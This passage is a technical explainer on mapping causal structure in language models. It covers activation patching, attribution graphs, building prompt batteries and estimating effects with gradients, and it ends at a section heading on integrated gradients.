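# Mapping causal structure in language models across thousands of prompts

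## What a causal map is and what a single prompt can show

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that explains what a neural network does by examining its internal parts. In a large language model, the kind of network behind ChatGPT and Claude, these parts develop their roles during training. Engineers don't assign the roles, so researchers have to work them out afterwards.

A causal map describes which parts of a model cause one of its behaviours, and through which connections. A part must influence the behaviour to belong on the map, not just be active when it occurs. For example, a neuron may fire whenever the model is about to name a city but have no effect on which city it names. Researchers test for an effect by changing the neuron's value and checking whether the output changes.

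Many of the best-known maps describe a single prompt (the text a model receives as input) or a handful. Researchers can also build a map from a prompt battery, a set of hundreds or thousands of prompts that follow a stated rule and together represent one behaviour. How much a battery adds depends on how much a single prompt already shows, which depends on how the measurements work.

### The parts of a transformer

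Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and predicts the next token. It represents each token as a long list of numbers, a vector, and updates these vectors through a stack of layers. Researchers call the running vector at each token position the residual stream. Each layer changes it in two steps, which Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, set out as a pair of equations. In words:

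- stream after attention = stream before + the outputs of all attention heads
- stream after the layer = stream after attention + the output of the MLP block

An attention head moves information between positions. For each token, it computes weights over that token and the ones before it, then adds a mixture of information from those positions to the stream in proportion to the weights. An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block works on one position at a time and feeds the vector through a wide bank of simple units called neurons. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that has become the field's standard model for experiments, has 12 layers with 12 heads in each.

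After the last layer, the model turns the final vector into logits, one number for every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula, the softmax, converts the logits into probabilities for the next token, and a higher logit gives a higher probability.

Heads and MLP blocks only add to the stream, so the final vector is the original token vector plus one term per component. We can therefore reasonably ask how much any one component contributed. This is hard to answer because later components take the output of earlier ones as input, so changing one term alters many of the others.

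### Activation patching

Activation patching addresses the question experimentally. The researcher replaces a component's internal value on one prompt with its value on another and measures how the output changes. The two prompts must differ in the one fact that should change the answer. For example, *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) uses "The Eiffel Tower is in" (answer "Paris") as the clean prompt and "The Colosseum is in" (answer "Rome") as the corrupted one.

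The experiment has three runs. In the first, the model processes the clean prompt while the researcher saves the output of every component of interest. In the second, the model processes the corrupted prompt to give a baseline. In the third, the model processes the corrupted prompt again, but the researcher replaces one component's output with the value saved from the clean run. If this restores the answer "Paris", that component carries information that distinguishes the two landmarks.

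The usual measure of "comes back" is the logit difference, here the logit for "Paris" minus the logit for "Rome". The figures below are invented.

| Run | Logit for "Paris" | Logit for "Rome" | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean prompt | 15 | 10 | 5 |
| Corrupted prompt | 9 | 14 | −5 |
| Corrupted prompt, component A restored | 12 | 11 | 1 |
| Corrupted prompt, component B restored | 9.2 | 13.7 | −4.5 |
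| Corrupted prompt, component C restored | 9 | 8 | 1 |

A component's effect score is the share of the gap in logit difference between the corrupted and clean runs that its patch closes. Here the gap is 5 − (−5) = 10. Restoring A moves the logit difference from −5 to 1, a change of 6, so A scores 6/10 = 0.6. B scores 0.05. A score of 0 means the patch had no effect on the logit difference, and a score of 1 means it fully restored the clean value. Scores can be negative because restoring some components moves the logit difference away from the right answer.

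Component C also scores 0.6, but only because patching it lowered the logit for "Rome". The logit for "Paris" stayed at 9, its value in the corrupted run. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) warn about this problem in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. A patch that merely damages the model tends to lower the logit of whichever answer the corrupted prompt favours, which raises the logit difference as a repair would. They advise checking the two logits separately. They still trust the logit difference more than other measures, partly because it is unaffected by a component that raises the logits of all city names equally. It is also close to additive, whereas adding 2 to one logit can raise that answer's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where the probability started.

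The choice of prompt pair also affects what patching can find. Heimersheim and Nanda pair "The Colosseum is in" with "The Louvre is in" to find the components that process the landmark. Pairing the Colosseum prompt with its Italian translation finds the components that identify the language. A component with the same output on both prompts scores zero, however much the model relies on it, because the patch swaps its value for an identical one. So patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" will not find the components that signal that a country comes next, because both prompts need that signal.

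### Necessary parts and sufficient parts

The procedure above, called denoising, restores a clean value in a corrupted run. It tests whether a component is sufficient to bring the behaviour back. Noising inserts a corrupted value into a clean run to see whether the behaviour breaks, which tests whether the component is necessary.

Noising and denoising can find different components, as Heimersheim and Nanda show with a toy example. Suppose heads X and Y both feed a component Z, which produces the right answer only if both heads deliver the right signal. Restoring just one head in a corrupted run (denoising) does nothing because the other is still wrong, but corrupting either head in a clean run (noising) breaks the behaviour. Noising therefore finds all three components, while denoising finds only Z. Now suppose Z needs only one of the two signals. Corrupting one head then does nothing because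 the other still delivers the right signal, so noising misses both heads and denoising finds them.

Real models contain both arrangements. The first occurs wherever a later head depends on an earlier one. The second occurs with backup heads, which contribute little until a researcher disables the heads that normally perform the task. A component may therefore fail the test of necessity even though it produces most of the effect on an ordinary run.

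The word "sufficient" needs similar care. In another of Heimersheim and Nanda's toy cases, a head copies "Nobel" to the position of the word "Peace", and a neuron combines the two words and raises the logit for "Prize". Restoring the head alone does not bring "Prize" back, but restoring the neuron alone does, because the neuron's clean value already contains the results of everything upstream. The neuron is sufficient only in the sense that the whole answer passes through it.

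Researchers learn little from one patch, so they repeat the procedure for every component of interest. *PatchLens* (2026), a guide to these techniques for non-experts, points out that researchers sweep over layers, token positions and prompt pairs.

### From hand-built circuits to attribution graphs

A circuit is a small subgraph of the model, made up of components and the connections (edges) between them, that researchers think produces a behaviour. In the best-known early example, *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied sentences that introduce two people and then repeat one of the names, such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". GPT-2 small completes this with "Mary", the indirect object. They worked backwards from the logits using path patching, a refinement of ordinary patching that sends a patched value only to a chosen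 target instead of everything downstream, so that it tests an edge rather than a component. They found 26 attention heads in seven classes. The main classes detect the repeated name, steer attention away from it, and copy the remaining name to the output.

This work was slow and manual, but it used many prompts. Wang and colleagues generated sentences from 15 templates, which are fixed frames with slots for names, places and objects, and averaged their measurements over many samples. On more than 100,000 such sentences, the model preferred the right name 99.3 percent of the time, with a mean logit difference of 3.56. Their circuit describes the model's average behavior on one narrow family of sentences. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) found different circuits for different sentence formats within the same task, a difference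 that the average hides.

A circuit made of whole heads is coarse, and this one left the MLP blocks largely unexplained. Single neurons are smaller units, but many of them respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore turned to features, which are directions in the model's internal activity. A small trained network, called a learned dictionary, identifies these directions and treats each as one unit of meaning. People or other language models then label each feature from the texts on which it is active and the output tokens it promotes. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) gives some typical labels. A "Texas (state)" feature responds to mentions of Texas and of places in Texas, and it promotes tokens such as "Texas" and "Texan". A "say capital city" feature is active on small words that come before a place name, and it promotes names such as "Washington" and "Beijing".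 Some labels fit less well. For example, one feature active on a prompt about a state capital turned out to respond to capital in the financial sense.

Dunefsky and colleagues worked out how to build circuits from such units using transcoders. A transcoder is a trained substitute for an MLP block. It takes the block's input and approximates its output using a much larger set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues extended transcoders so that a feature in one layer can contribute to the MLP outputs of all later layers, and used them to draw attribution graphs.

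An attribution graph describes one prompt. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the features active on it, the candidate outputs, and error nodes for whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce. Each edge gives the size of one node's direct contribution to another. Even a pruned graph can have hundreds of nodes, so researchers group features with similar roles into supernodes. The graph describes a stand-in for the model. Attention patterns in the stand-in are fixed at the values they had on that prompt, so the graph shows what information moved between positions but not why attention moved it. For both reasons, the graph is a hypothesis about the real model, and researchers test it by changing feature values in the real model and checking the output. A follow-up on the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic's interpretability team publishes, later added a way to break down attention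 as well.

The new method made it far easier to study a single case. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) released *circuit-tracer*, an open-source library that finds a circuit from one prompt. They contrast this with earlier work, which required building a data set and a measure first. Skipping the data set is convenient, but it also means researchers no longer have to look at more than one sentence.

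### The capital of the state containing Dallas

The standard illustration of an attribution graph uses the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The right continuation is "Austin", and a model could produce it in two obvious ways. It could first retrieve that Dallas is in Texas and then that the capital of Texas is Austin. Or it could have learned a direct association between Dallas and Austin from its training text, which would make the intermediate step unnecessary.

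Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced this prompt in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, and found both an indirect path and a direct one. On the indirect path, "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, which combined with features for "capital" to promote "Austin". Other edges ran directly from "Dallas" to "Austin". The team then suppressed each group of features in the real model. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened the "Texas" features but had little effect on the "say a capital" features, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing "capital" weakened "say a capital" but had little effect on "Texas". When they replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features, taken from a matching prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

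The result also holds in Gemma-2-2B, a much smaller open model from Google. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues described it in August 2025, writing for a group of laboratories that had reproduced the method. They report that the model activates "Texas" features and then "say Austin" features, and their graph also contains shortcut paths directly from Dallas to Austin.

Hanna and colleagues measured the effect of the swap. Beforehand, Gemma-2-2B gave "Austin" a probability of 0.441, and no other token exceeded 0.08. They then multiplied the "Texas" features by −4 and set the "California" features to ten times their original strength. "Sacramento" rose to 0.303 and "Austin" fell to 0.087.

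The difference between two tokens' logits is the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. Before the swap, "Sacramento" was not among the top five tokens, so its probability was at most 0.036 and its logit was at least 2.5 below that of "Austin". After the swap, its logit was about 1.2 above that of "Austin". The intervention therefore had a large effect, changing the logit difference by at least 3.7.

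The swap also multiplies features by −4 or by 10, which pushes them well outside their values on the original prompts, whereas activation patching inserts a value that the model produced on some prompt. The swap therefore shows that the Texas step can control the answer more clearly than it shows how much the step normally contributes. We can't tell from the published figures whether the remaining 0.087 for "Austin" came through the shortcut or from incomplete suppression.

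Other researchers have since studied the same prompt. In *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*, Lin (2025) suppressed the "capital" step and got "Texas" as the answer. Suppressing the "Texas" step gave "Albany", the capital of New York. He calls such results "pretty strong evidence" for the circuit, though not proof. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) repeats the analysis in Llama 3.1 8B with ordinary neurons instead of features. Automatic tracing returned 257 neurons. The researchers picked 23 of these by hand, which fell into the same six groups that Lindsey and colleagues had described. Steering five of the six groups changed the model's top answer. Franco and colleagues have traced a nearly identical prompt in Gemma-2-2B with a method that needs neither transcoders nor patching.

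This is about as well supported as any single-prompt finding. The replications vary the model, the unit of analysis and the tracing method, but they barely vary the prompt.

### An execution trace and an algorithm

Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues describe attribution graphs as "execution traces" rather than general algorithms. They write that a graph can show how a model computes 57 + 39, but not directly how it computes x + y for any x and y.

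A causal map of a single prompt is like a log of the steps that a program took on one input. Suppose the program adds numbers using the method that children learn at school. On 57 + 39, it adds 7 and 9, writes down 6, carries 1, and arrives at 96. On 52 + 31, it has nothing to carry, so someone who saw only that log would not learn that the method has a carrying step. The log for 57 + 39 records that 7 and 9 led to a final 6, but a general rule and a memorised table of digit pairs would both produce that entry, so a reader could not tell from this log alone which one the program used.

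A similar ambiguity has come up in practice. Graphs of addition problems tend to contain features that respond to particular combinations of inputs, which Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues call lookup-table features. Other researchers have presented evidence that transformers represent numbers along a helix and add them by operations similar to trigonometry. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues say that such discoveries often come from studying many related prompts together. But they also suspect that transcoders break up this kind of geometric structure, so using more prompts may not fully solve the problem.

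Dunefsky and colleagues give an example. Suppose patching on one input shows that a feature for Polish surnames causes a later feature to activate. This single experiment doesn't show whether a feature for English surnames would do the same on another input, or whether there are inputs where the Polish-surname feature is active and the later one is not.

Their own answer is to look at the weights. With transcoders, the direct contribution of an earlier feature to a later one at the same token is a product:

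contribution = activation of the earlier feature on this prompt × fixed weight between the two features

The first factor is specific to the trace, but the second is the same for every prompt, so in principle a researcher could read general connections from the weights without running any prompts. This has worked only in part. Ameisen and colleagues used the fixed weights to explain how a model adds small numbers, but they found that these weights are often harder to interpret than the graph for a single prompt, because many of them reflect interference between features. When information travels through an attention head, its contribution also depends on the attention pattern, which changes from prompt to prompt. For most behaviours, it seems that researchers still have to run other inputs to learn how a model handles them.

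A single prompt can still refute a claim that something never happens. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* presents its case studies as "existence proofs", which is a fair description of their strength. In the Dallas experiments, the graph and the interventions together establish that a pathway through Texas existed in these models and mattered to this answer. That is enough to refute the view that language models answer such questions only from stored associations.

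They do not establish how often the model takes that route. The balance between the Texas step and the shortcut could well differ for a small town that the training text rarely mentions, or for a city that is itself the state capital. For some cities, the model may name the right capital with no detectable state step, and for others the step may be present and the answer still wrong. The published graphs are not a random sample from which to estimate the frequency, since Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying results on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. As late as November 2025, Hanna and colleagues listed combining circuits from several inputs into one coherent mechanism as an unsolved problem.

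## Building the prompt battery

To estimate how often a model reaches a state capital by way of the state, a researcher needs prompts that follow a fixed rule, whether or not they give clear graphs. Building such a battery takes five steps:

1. Name the behaviour and the population of prompts that the claim is about.
2. Choose the templates and the fillers, the words that go into their slots.
3. Pair each prompt with a corrupted one.
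4. Check that the model performs the task.
5. Split the set before looking at any results.

The invented example below takes the Dallas question through all five steps and ends with 2,000 prompt pairs. Building the published batteries meant settling the same questions.

### The behaviour and its population

The label "two-hop capital questions" describes prompts that require two facts in a row, first a city's state and then that state's capital. The researcher also needs a definition that settles whether any given prompt belongs. For example, a prompt could belong if it mentions a US city that is not a state capital and the right continuation is the capital of that city's state. The population is every prompt the researcher wants the claim to cover, in this case every ordinary English phrasing of the question for every such city. Nobody can list them all, so the battery is a sample.

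This definition groups prompts as a person would, but the model may group them differently. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) informally describe a task as a set of prompts that a person could handle with one procedure. For the sentences about Mary and John, the procedure is to find all the names, remove the duplicates and output what is left. But they found that models use different circuits for different templates of the same task, and suggest instead defining a task as the set of prompts for which the model uses the same circuit.

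Their definition can't be used to build a battery, though it may be useful for describing results. The researcher would have to trace the circuits before knowing which prompts to include, and "one circuit handles the whole task" would become true by definition. It seems better to build the battery on the human definition and then find out how many circuits handle the task.

The definition also determines which prompts the battery excludes. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* uses 100 capital questions, one for each US state and 50 with a country as the middle step, so its set covers a broader behaviour than the example here. But with only one question per state, the set can't separate the effect of the state from the effect of the particular city.

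### Templates and fillers

The example crosses every filler with every template:

50 states × 4 cities × 10 phrasings = 2,000 prompts

The researcher needs a rule for choosing cities, such as taking the four most populous in each state apart from the capital. Some names are unsuitable. "Virginia Beach" contains the name of its state, so the model doesn't have to retrieve it. Kansas City, Missouri, contains the name of a different state, and there is a Portland in both Oregon and Maine. The researcher should write down the exclusions before running the model, because afterwards it is tempting to exclude cities that gave awkward results.

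The rule also favours large cities, so the battery provides little evidence about small towns. But city size varies by state, and the fourth Wyoming city on the list has little more than 20,000 people. A difference between Texas and Wyoming could therefore come from the state or from the size of its cities.

Each phrasing must make the capital the natural next word. "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" does this for almost any model. *ADAG* (2026), a study of automatic graph description, uses the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" with a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained to follow instructions. A model without that training might not follow the question with an answer.

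Ten phrasings of a prompt may amount to fewer than ten different tests. Franco and colleagues built one of the larger published batteries for the task with two names. They wrote 15 wordings, put the names in either order, and sampled 100 examples of each combination, for a total of 3,000 prompts. Because every wording appears equally often with each name order, they could compare the effects of the two. Name order mattered more in one model and wording in another. But some of the wordings are very similar. Two differ only in whether they open with "Then" or "Afterwards", and another two differ only in whether the sentence repeats the name of the object or uses "it".

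Larger changes to the prompts seem to matter more. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) built 32 variants of four tasks by changing the syntax, complexity or subject matter. Each variant had 600 prompts for finding a circuit and 200 held-out prompts for testing it. They then checked whether a circuit found on one variant reproduced the model's behaviour on another. This worked in both directions in only 43 of 136 comparisons.

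Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, report a milder effect of paraphrasing. Circuits from paraphrased prompts had an average Jaccard index of 0.80, meaning two circuits shared, on average, 80 percent of the edges found in either. The two results are hard to compare because one measures performance and the other overlap, and light paraphrases may change less than a new sentence structure does. This is a reason to include direct questions and phrasings that put the city first or last in the capitals battery, rather than ten synonyms for "containing".

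A battery can also hold the template fixed and vary the fillers systematically. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* to see whether a circuit depends on how common the words are. In their pure copying task, the model reads five words, a target word, ten unrelated words and then the first five again, and has to produce the target. They used Pythia, a family of open models whose training text is public, so they could count how often each word occurs in it.

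The team kept only whole words in plain Latin letters, dropped the most and least frequent words, and divided the rest into five frequency bands. Within each band, the most common words are about 3.5 times as frequent as the least common. Since rare words tend to be longer and more often capitalised, the team used only lowercase words and matched word lengths across bands. This left 703 words in each of four bands. The rarest band had only 97 lowercase words, too few to match, so the team analysed it separately. A control condition drew words from all four matched bands in proportion to their frequency.

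For each of these five conditions, they drew fresh words three times and generated 1,500 sequences per draw, with 1,050 for finding the circuit, 225 for validation and 225 for testing. The repeated draws show how much circuits vary within a band, without which differences between bands would be hard to interpret. They set the threshold for keeping an edge using only the control condition, so they could not tune it to a particular band.

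### The corrupted prompt

The usual rule is to remove the relevant information and change little else. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook-style treatment of deep learning theory, gives this rule. In the capitals battery, this means keeping the phrasing and replacing the city with one from another state, for example Dallas with Oakland.

Three practical conditions follow:

- The two city names should have the same number of tokens, so that each position in one prompt has a counterpart in the other.
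- The two capitals should begin with different tokens. If a tokeniser splits "Columbus" and "Columbia" so that both start with the same fragment, the logit difference on that token is zero whatever the model knows.
- The partner states should vary. If every corrupted prompt were about California, the map would partly describe how the model handles California.

Pairing the Colosseum prompt with different partners picks out different components, and *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026), a study of multiple-choice questions, goes as far as saying that the corrupted prompt "essentially defines the task". The same Dallas prompt can support several different investigations:

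| Change to the Dallas prompt | What differs | What patching can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| "Dallas" becomes "Oakland" | City, state and capital | Components that carry any of these three |
| "capital" becomes "governor" | The fact requested | Components that process the request for a capital |
| "Dallas" becomes "Houston" | The city only | Whether a supposed "Texas" component has interchangeable values for Texan cities |
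| Random noise added to "Dallas" | Potentially everything about the word | Components that carry any information about it, including that it is a city |

The third row has no ordinary effect score because the right answer is "Austin" on both prompts. It works as a control. If a component carries only the state, moving its value from the Houston prompt to the Dallas prompt should change very little.

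On multiple-choice questions, the choice of corrupted prompt can greatly change the circuit a researcher finds. A model has to work out which option is right and then produce its letter. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* uses two kinds of corrupted prompt, one that swaps the correct letter and one that swaps the correct content. *Query Circuits* (2025) reports that one form of corruption leads to edges that connect the question with the choices, while another leads mostly to edges that match letters. A researcher who used only the corruption that leads to letter-matching edges could easily conclude that the model barely uses the question.

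Méloux and colleagues state the dependence formally. Simplifying their notation slightly, the quantity that a battery estimates for each component is

average score = average over prompt pairs of (output with the component's corrupted value − output of the clean run)

The average is over pairs of clean and corrupted prompts, so the population in the first step is a population of pairs. Two teams that use the same clean prompts but different corrupted ones are estimating different quantities, and adding more prompts won't make their results converge.

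Méloux and colleagues corrupted prompts to GPT-2 small with random noise instead of different words. They added the noise to the vectors that represent the input tokens and tried nine amplitudes from 0.01 to 5. The circuits changed with the amplitude, and the overlap between circuits varied most near 0.2. Noise is convenient because nobody has to write a matching prompt, but its amplitude has no natural value, so they recommend trying several and reporting how the circuit changes. Swapping words avoids the choice of amplitude, but the researcher still has to decide which word to swap.

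### Prompts that the model gets wrong

The next step is to measure accuracy, since there is little point in asking how a model performs a task it can't do. Accuracy should be measured on pairs of prompts, with a pair counted as correct only if both answers are right. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026), models had to choose "is" after "The key to the cabinet" and "are" after "The keys to the cabinet". Early in training, the models preferred the singular verb every time, which gives the right answer on half of the prompts with no grasp of agreement, but on almost none of the pairs.

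Many researchers go further and discard individual prompts that the model gets wrong. Franco and colleagues traced only the prompts that the model answered correctly. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, drops the questions about cities that the model gets wrong. *RAVEL* (2024), the data set behind those questions, generally does the same, both to let researchers concentrate on why models succeed and to avoid the different biases that methods may have on wrong predictions.

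Another reason is that calculating an effect score involves dividing by the gap between the clean and corrupted runs, so a trivial change can produce an enormous score when the model hardly distinguishes the two prompts. Wu and colleagues found that the worst values of a related measure came mostly from prompts with a gap near zero.

These are good reasons to treat errors separately, but discarding the errors limits the claim to prompts the model answers correctly. Suppose, with invented figures, that the model answers 840 of 1,120 prompts correctly. The state step is detectable on 90 percent of those prompts and 40 percent of the others, which makes 756 + 112 = 868 prompts, or 77.5 percent of the total. A researcher who kept only correct answers would report 90 percent, which is too high for the behaviour as a whole.

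Filtering out the prompts that the model answered incorrectly would also prevent the researcher from checking whether the state step is related to getting the answer right. On the 100 capital questions, suppressing the features for the state or country lowered the probability of the correct answer, and doubling them raised it, whether or not the model had originally answered correctly. This is some evidence that the step can be present and useful even when the final answer is wrong, which the researcher could not have seen in a filtered battery.

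A circuit that matches the model on prompts the model gets right may also explain little about its errors. Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, compared several circuits' answers with GPT-2 small's on the task with two names. The circuits gave the same answer as the full model on 97.3 to 99.5 percent of the prompts that the model got right, but on only 11.4 to 41.7 percent of those it got wrong. One of these circuits had been trained to match the model's full range of output probabilities. The errors seem to arise largely outside these circuits, and a battery made up only of prompts the model gets right cannot reveal their source.

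Filtering also unbalances the design. It removes the most prompts for obscure cities and awkward phrasings, and it removes different prompts for each model, so two models that start with the same battery end up with different samples. It is safer to keep every prompt, record whether the model answered correctly, and report results for correct and incorrect answers separately. When the gap is too small for the effect score to be useful, the raw change in logit difference can still be reported.

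### Splitting before looking

The last step is to set prompts aside to test the map later. Holding out pairs at random would probably leave every state and every phrasing in both the discovery set and the test set. The test would then show only that the result doesn't depend on which pairs were in the discovery set.

A stricter split holds out whole states and whole phrasings. Setting aside 10 states and 3 phrasings divides the 2,000 pairs into four cells:

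| | 7 discovery phrasings | 3 new phrasings |
|---|---|---|
| **40 discovery states** | 1,120 pairs | 480 pairs |
| **10 new states** | 280 pairs | 120 pairs |

The researcher uses only the 1,120 pairs to build and tune the map. They can make tuning choices, such as how many edges to keep, by leaving out one of the seven phrasings at a time.

The 480 pairs test whether the map depends on the wording. A map that fails this test may include components that respond to a particular sentence frame, or lack components the model uses for the new frames. The 280 pairs keep the wording and test whether the map depends on the states. The 120 pairs change both and come closest to testing the original claim. A map could pass the first two tests and fail this one, for example if the model can handle unfamiliar phrasing only for states whose facts it recalls very reliably.

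The test on new states also requires the researcher to specify what kind of map is being tested. A map of attention heads can apply to Ohio unchanged, but a map that contains a "Texas" feature can't, because the Ohio prompts will use an "Ohio" feature instead. For a feature map, the claim has to be about roles: some feature for the state becomes active and promotes the capital. The researcher should define in advance what counts as a feature for the state, or almost any active feature could pass.

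The split must also apply to corrupted prompts. If a discovery prompt about Dallas is paired with a corrupted prompt from a held-out state, the researcher has already used that state to build the map. Each prompt should therefore be paired with a corrupted prompt from its own group of states, in the same phrasing.

RAVEL provides a precedent for two of these cells. One of its settings, which corresponds to the 280-pair cell, splits the entities 50/25/25 into training, development and test sets and keeps the same templates. The other, which corresponds to the 480-pair cell, splits the templates in the same way and keeps the same entities. Neither setting splits both, so RAVEL has no counterpart to the 120-pair cell.

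The 480 pairs in these cells contain only three new phrasings, so the effective sample size for questions about wording is much closer to 3 than to 480. A researcher who cares mainly about wording would do better to write more phrasings and use fewer cities.

### From templates to natural text

Even the 120-pair cell contains only sentences the researcher wrote. Whether a finding extends to other people's text depends partly on the kind of finding.

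Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, distinguishes research that describes an individual case from research that uses a sample to draw conclusions about a population. He argues that interpretability research mostly aims to do the second but lacks clear principles for deciding what its samples represent. He mainly asks whether a circuit found in one model will exist in others and mentions prompts only as another source of variation, but much of his framework also applies to prompts.

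He asks in what respect two circuits could be "the same" and lists five possibilities: their function, their position in the network, when they develop during training, how they relate to other components, and the geometry of their weights or activity. When a circuit developed doesn't help to compare prompts within a single finished model, but the other distinctions do. "Some component carries the state to the end of the prompt" is a claim about function, "this attention head does it" is about position, and "the head receives it from these neurons" is about relations. The claim about function could hold in natural text while the other two fail, since a different head might do the same job in a different kind of sentence.

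Yao and colleagues provide one of the more direct tests. They found a circuit of 18 neurons and one attention head in a Pythia model with a billion parameters, using 400 pairs built from a single sentence structure, such as "The guard near the doctors". They then tried it on 80 sentences from WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They used two measures, shown here with the results on held-out sentences from the original template:

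| Test | Template | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the preference for the right verb lost when average values replace the circuit's own | 78% | 73% |
| Effect of swapping in the circuit's values from the other sentence, as a share of the effect of changing the subject | 83% | 82% |

The circuit also worked with new subjects, new verbs and most changes to the template. It failed when the prompt ended with an adverb, as in "The guard near the doctors often". The original template always has a noun immediately before the verb, and part of the circuit may depend on that.

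The WikiText sentences could hardly have revealed this problem, because nearly all of them have the same structure as the template, for example "The origins of Imagism are", and none has an adverb like "often" before the verb. The team also wrote the opposite-number versions by hand and converted past-tense verbs to the present. So the test shows that the circuit works on natural words and subjects in a familiar structure, but not that it handles agreement wherever it occurs in English.

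Using only unedited text creates other problems. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* also draws on 1,000 short Wikipedia passages, which are much closer to a sample of ordinary text. But the passages don't all elicit the same behaviour, and they aren't paired with corrupted versions. MIB's city questions combine the two approaches. Each prompt comes from a template, such as "Paris is in the continent of", but some of the values inserted into the model come from a free-form Wikipedia sentence about a city. This tests whether the model's internal representation of a city works outside the sentence in which it arose.

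The capitals battery can show that a route through the state exists without using natural text. Showing which components carry the state requires a test on natural sentences with varied structures. Templates can't show how often the model uses the route, because the battery gives Wyoming the same weight as Texas, while ordinary text surely mentions Texas far more. A real sentence that mentions both Dallas and Austin will also often contain the word "Texas", so the model doesn't need to work out the state.

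## Measuring effects on every prompt: exact patching and gradient estimates

The researcher needs an effect score for every component or edge on every prompt pair. Exact patching gives these scores one at a time, which is slow even in a small model. Gradients estimate all the scores at once, but some estimates are badly wrong. The usual compromise is to estimate every score with gradients and then patch a selection of edges exactly.

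### The effect score of a component and of an edge

For one component and one prompt pair,

effect score = output on the clean prompt with the component's corrupted value patched in − output on the clean prompt

The output is usually the logit difference. Suppose the difference between "Austin" and "Sacramento" is 5 on the Dallas prompt, and falls to 2 when one head's value comes from the Oakland prompt. The head's effect score is 2 − 5 = −3. The score is negative because the head supported the right answer, so corrupting it lowered the logit difference. This is the raw change, before dividing by the gap between the clean and corrupted runs.

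Researchers use path patching to measure the effect of an edge. To patch the edge from head A to head B, they subtract A's clean output from B's input and add A's corrupted output.

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, give the number of edges in GPT-2 small as 32,491. This number follows from the model's architecture. Each head uses its input in three ways: as queries and keys, which determine where the head attends, and as values, which determine what it copies. An edge into a head can end at any of the three. It can start at the token vectors or at any head or MLP block in an earlier layer. An MLP block also receives the heads of its own layer. Adding these up gives:

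- 31,320 edges into the 144 heads
- 1,014 edges into the 12 MLP blocks
- 157 edges into the logits

Méloux and colleagues put the number of forward passes for exact patching at 2 × edges × prompt pairs, which allows for a clean run and a patched run for every edge. For 1,000 pairs on GPT-2 small, that is 2 × 32,491 × 1,000 = 64,982,000 forward passes. Saving the clean runs and reusing them halves the total to about 32.5 million, which would take nine hours at an assumed speed of 1,000 prompts per second.

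Nine hours is bearable, but the running time rises steeply with model size. GPT-2 XL has 48 layers with 25 heads in each, which gives 2,235,025 edges when counted the same way. Each pass also takes about 13 times as much computation. Together, these increases would turn nine hours into about eleven months. Patching smaller units requires even more passes. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) calculate in *AtP* that Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, has 2.7 billion neuron activations to patch on a single prompt of 1,024 tokens.

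### Attribution patching

Attribution patching replaces the experiment with a straight-line approximation. Treat the output as a function f of one internal value, which is a₀ on the clean prompt and a₁ on the corrupted one. The exact effect score is f(a₁) − f(a₀). A first-order Taylor expansion around the clean value gives

f(a₁) ≈ f(a₀) + f′(a₀) × (a₁ − a₀)

and subtracting f(a₀) from both sides leaves

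estimated effect = gradient at the clean value × (corrupted value − clean value)

When the internal value is a vector, as most are, the researcher multiplies the gradient and the change in value entry by entry and adds up the results. For example, if the gradient is (2, 1, −0.5) and the change is (0.5, −1, 2), the estimate is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1.

The method is fast because of the backward pass, the procedure that computes gradients when a model is being trained. One backward pass gives the gradient of the output with respect to every internal value in the model. Neel Nanda proposed using it to approximate patching, and Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied the idea to edges. Their method is called edge attribution patching, or EAP:

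edge estimate = (sender's corrupted output − sender's clean output) · gradient with respect to the receiver's input

Each sender's output is one term in the sum that forms the receiver's input, so all edges into that input share one gradient. The whole calculation takes two forward passes and one backward pass per prompt pair, however many edges the model has.

Sign conventions vary. Hanna and colleagues use the gradient of a loss, defined as the negative of the output, so helpful edges get positive scores. The convention doesn't affect rankings by absolute value, but it matters when researchers combine scores from two software libraries.

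### Saturation and integrated gradients

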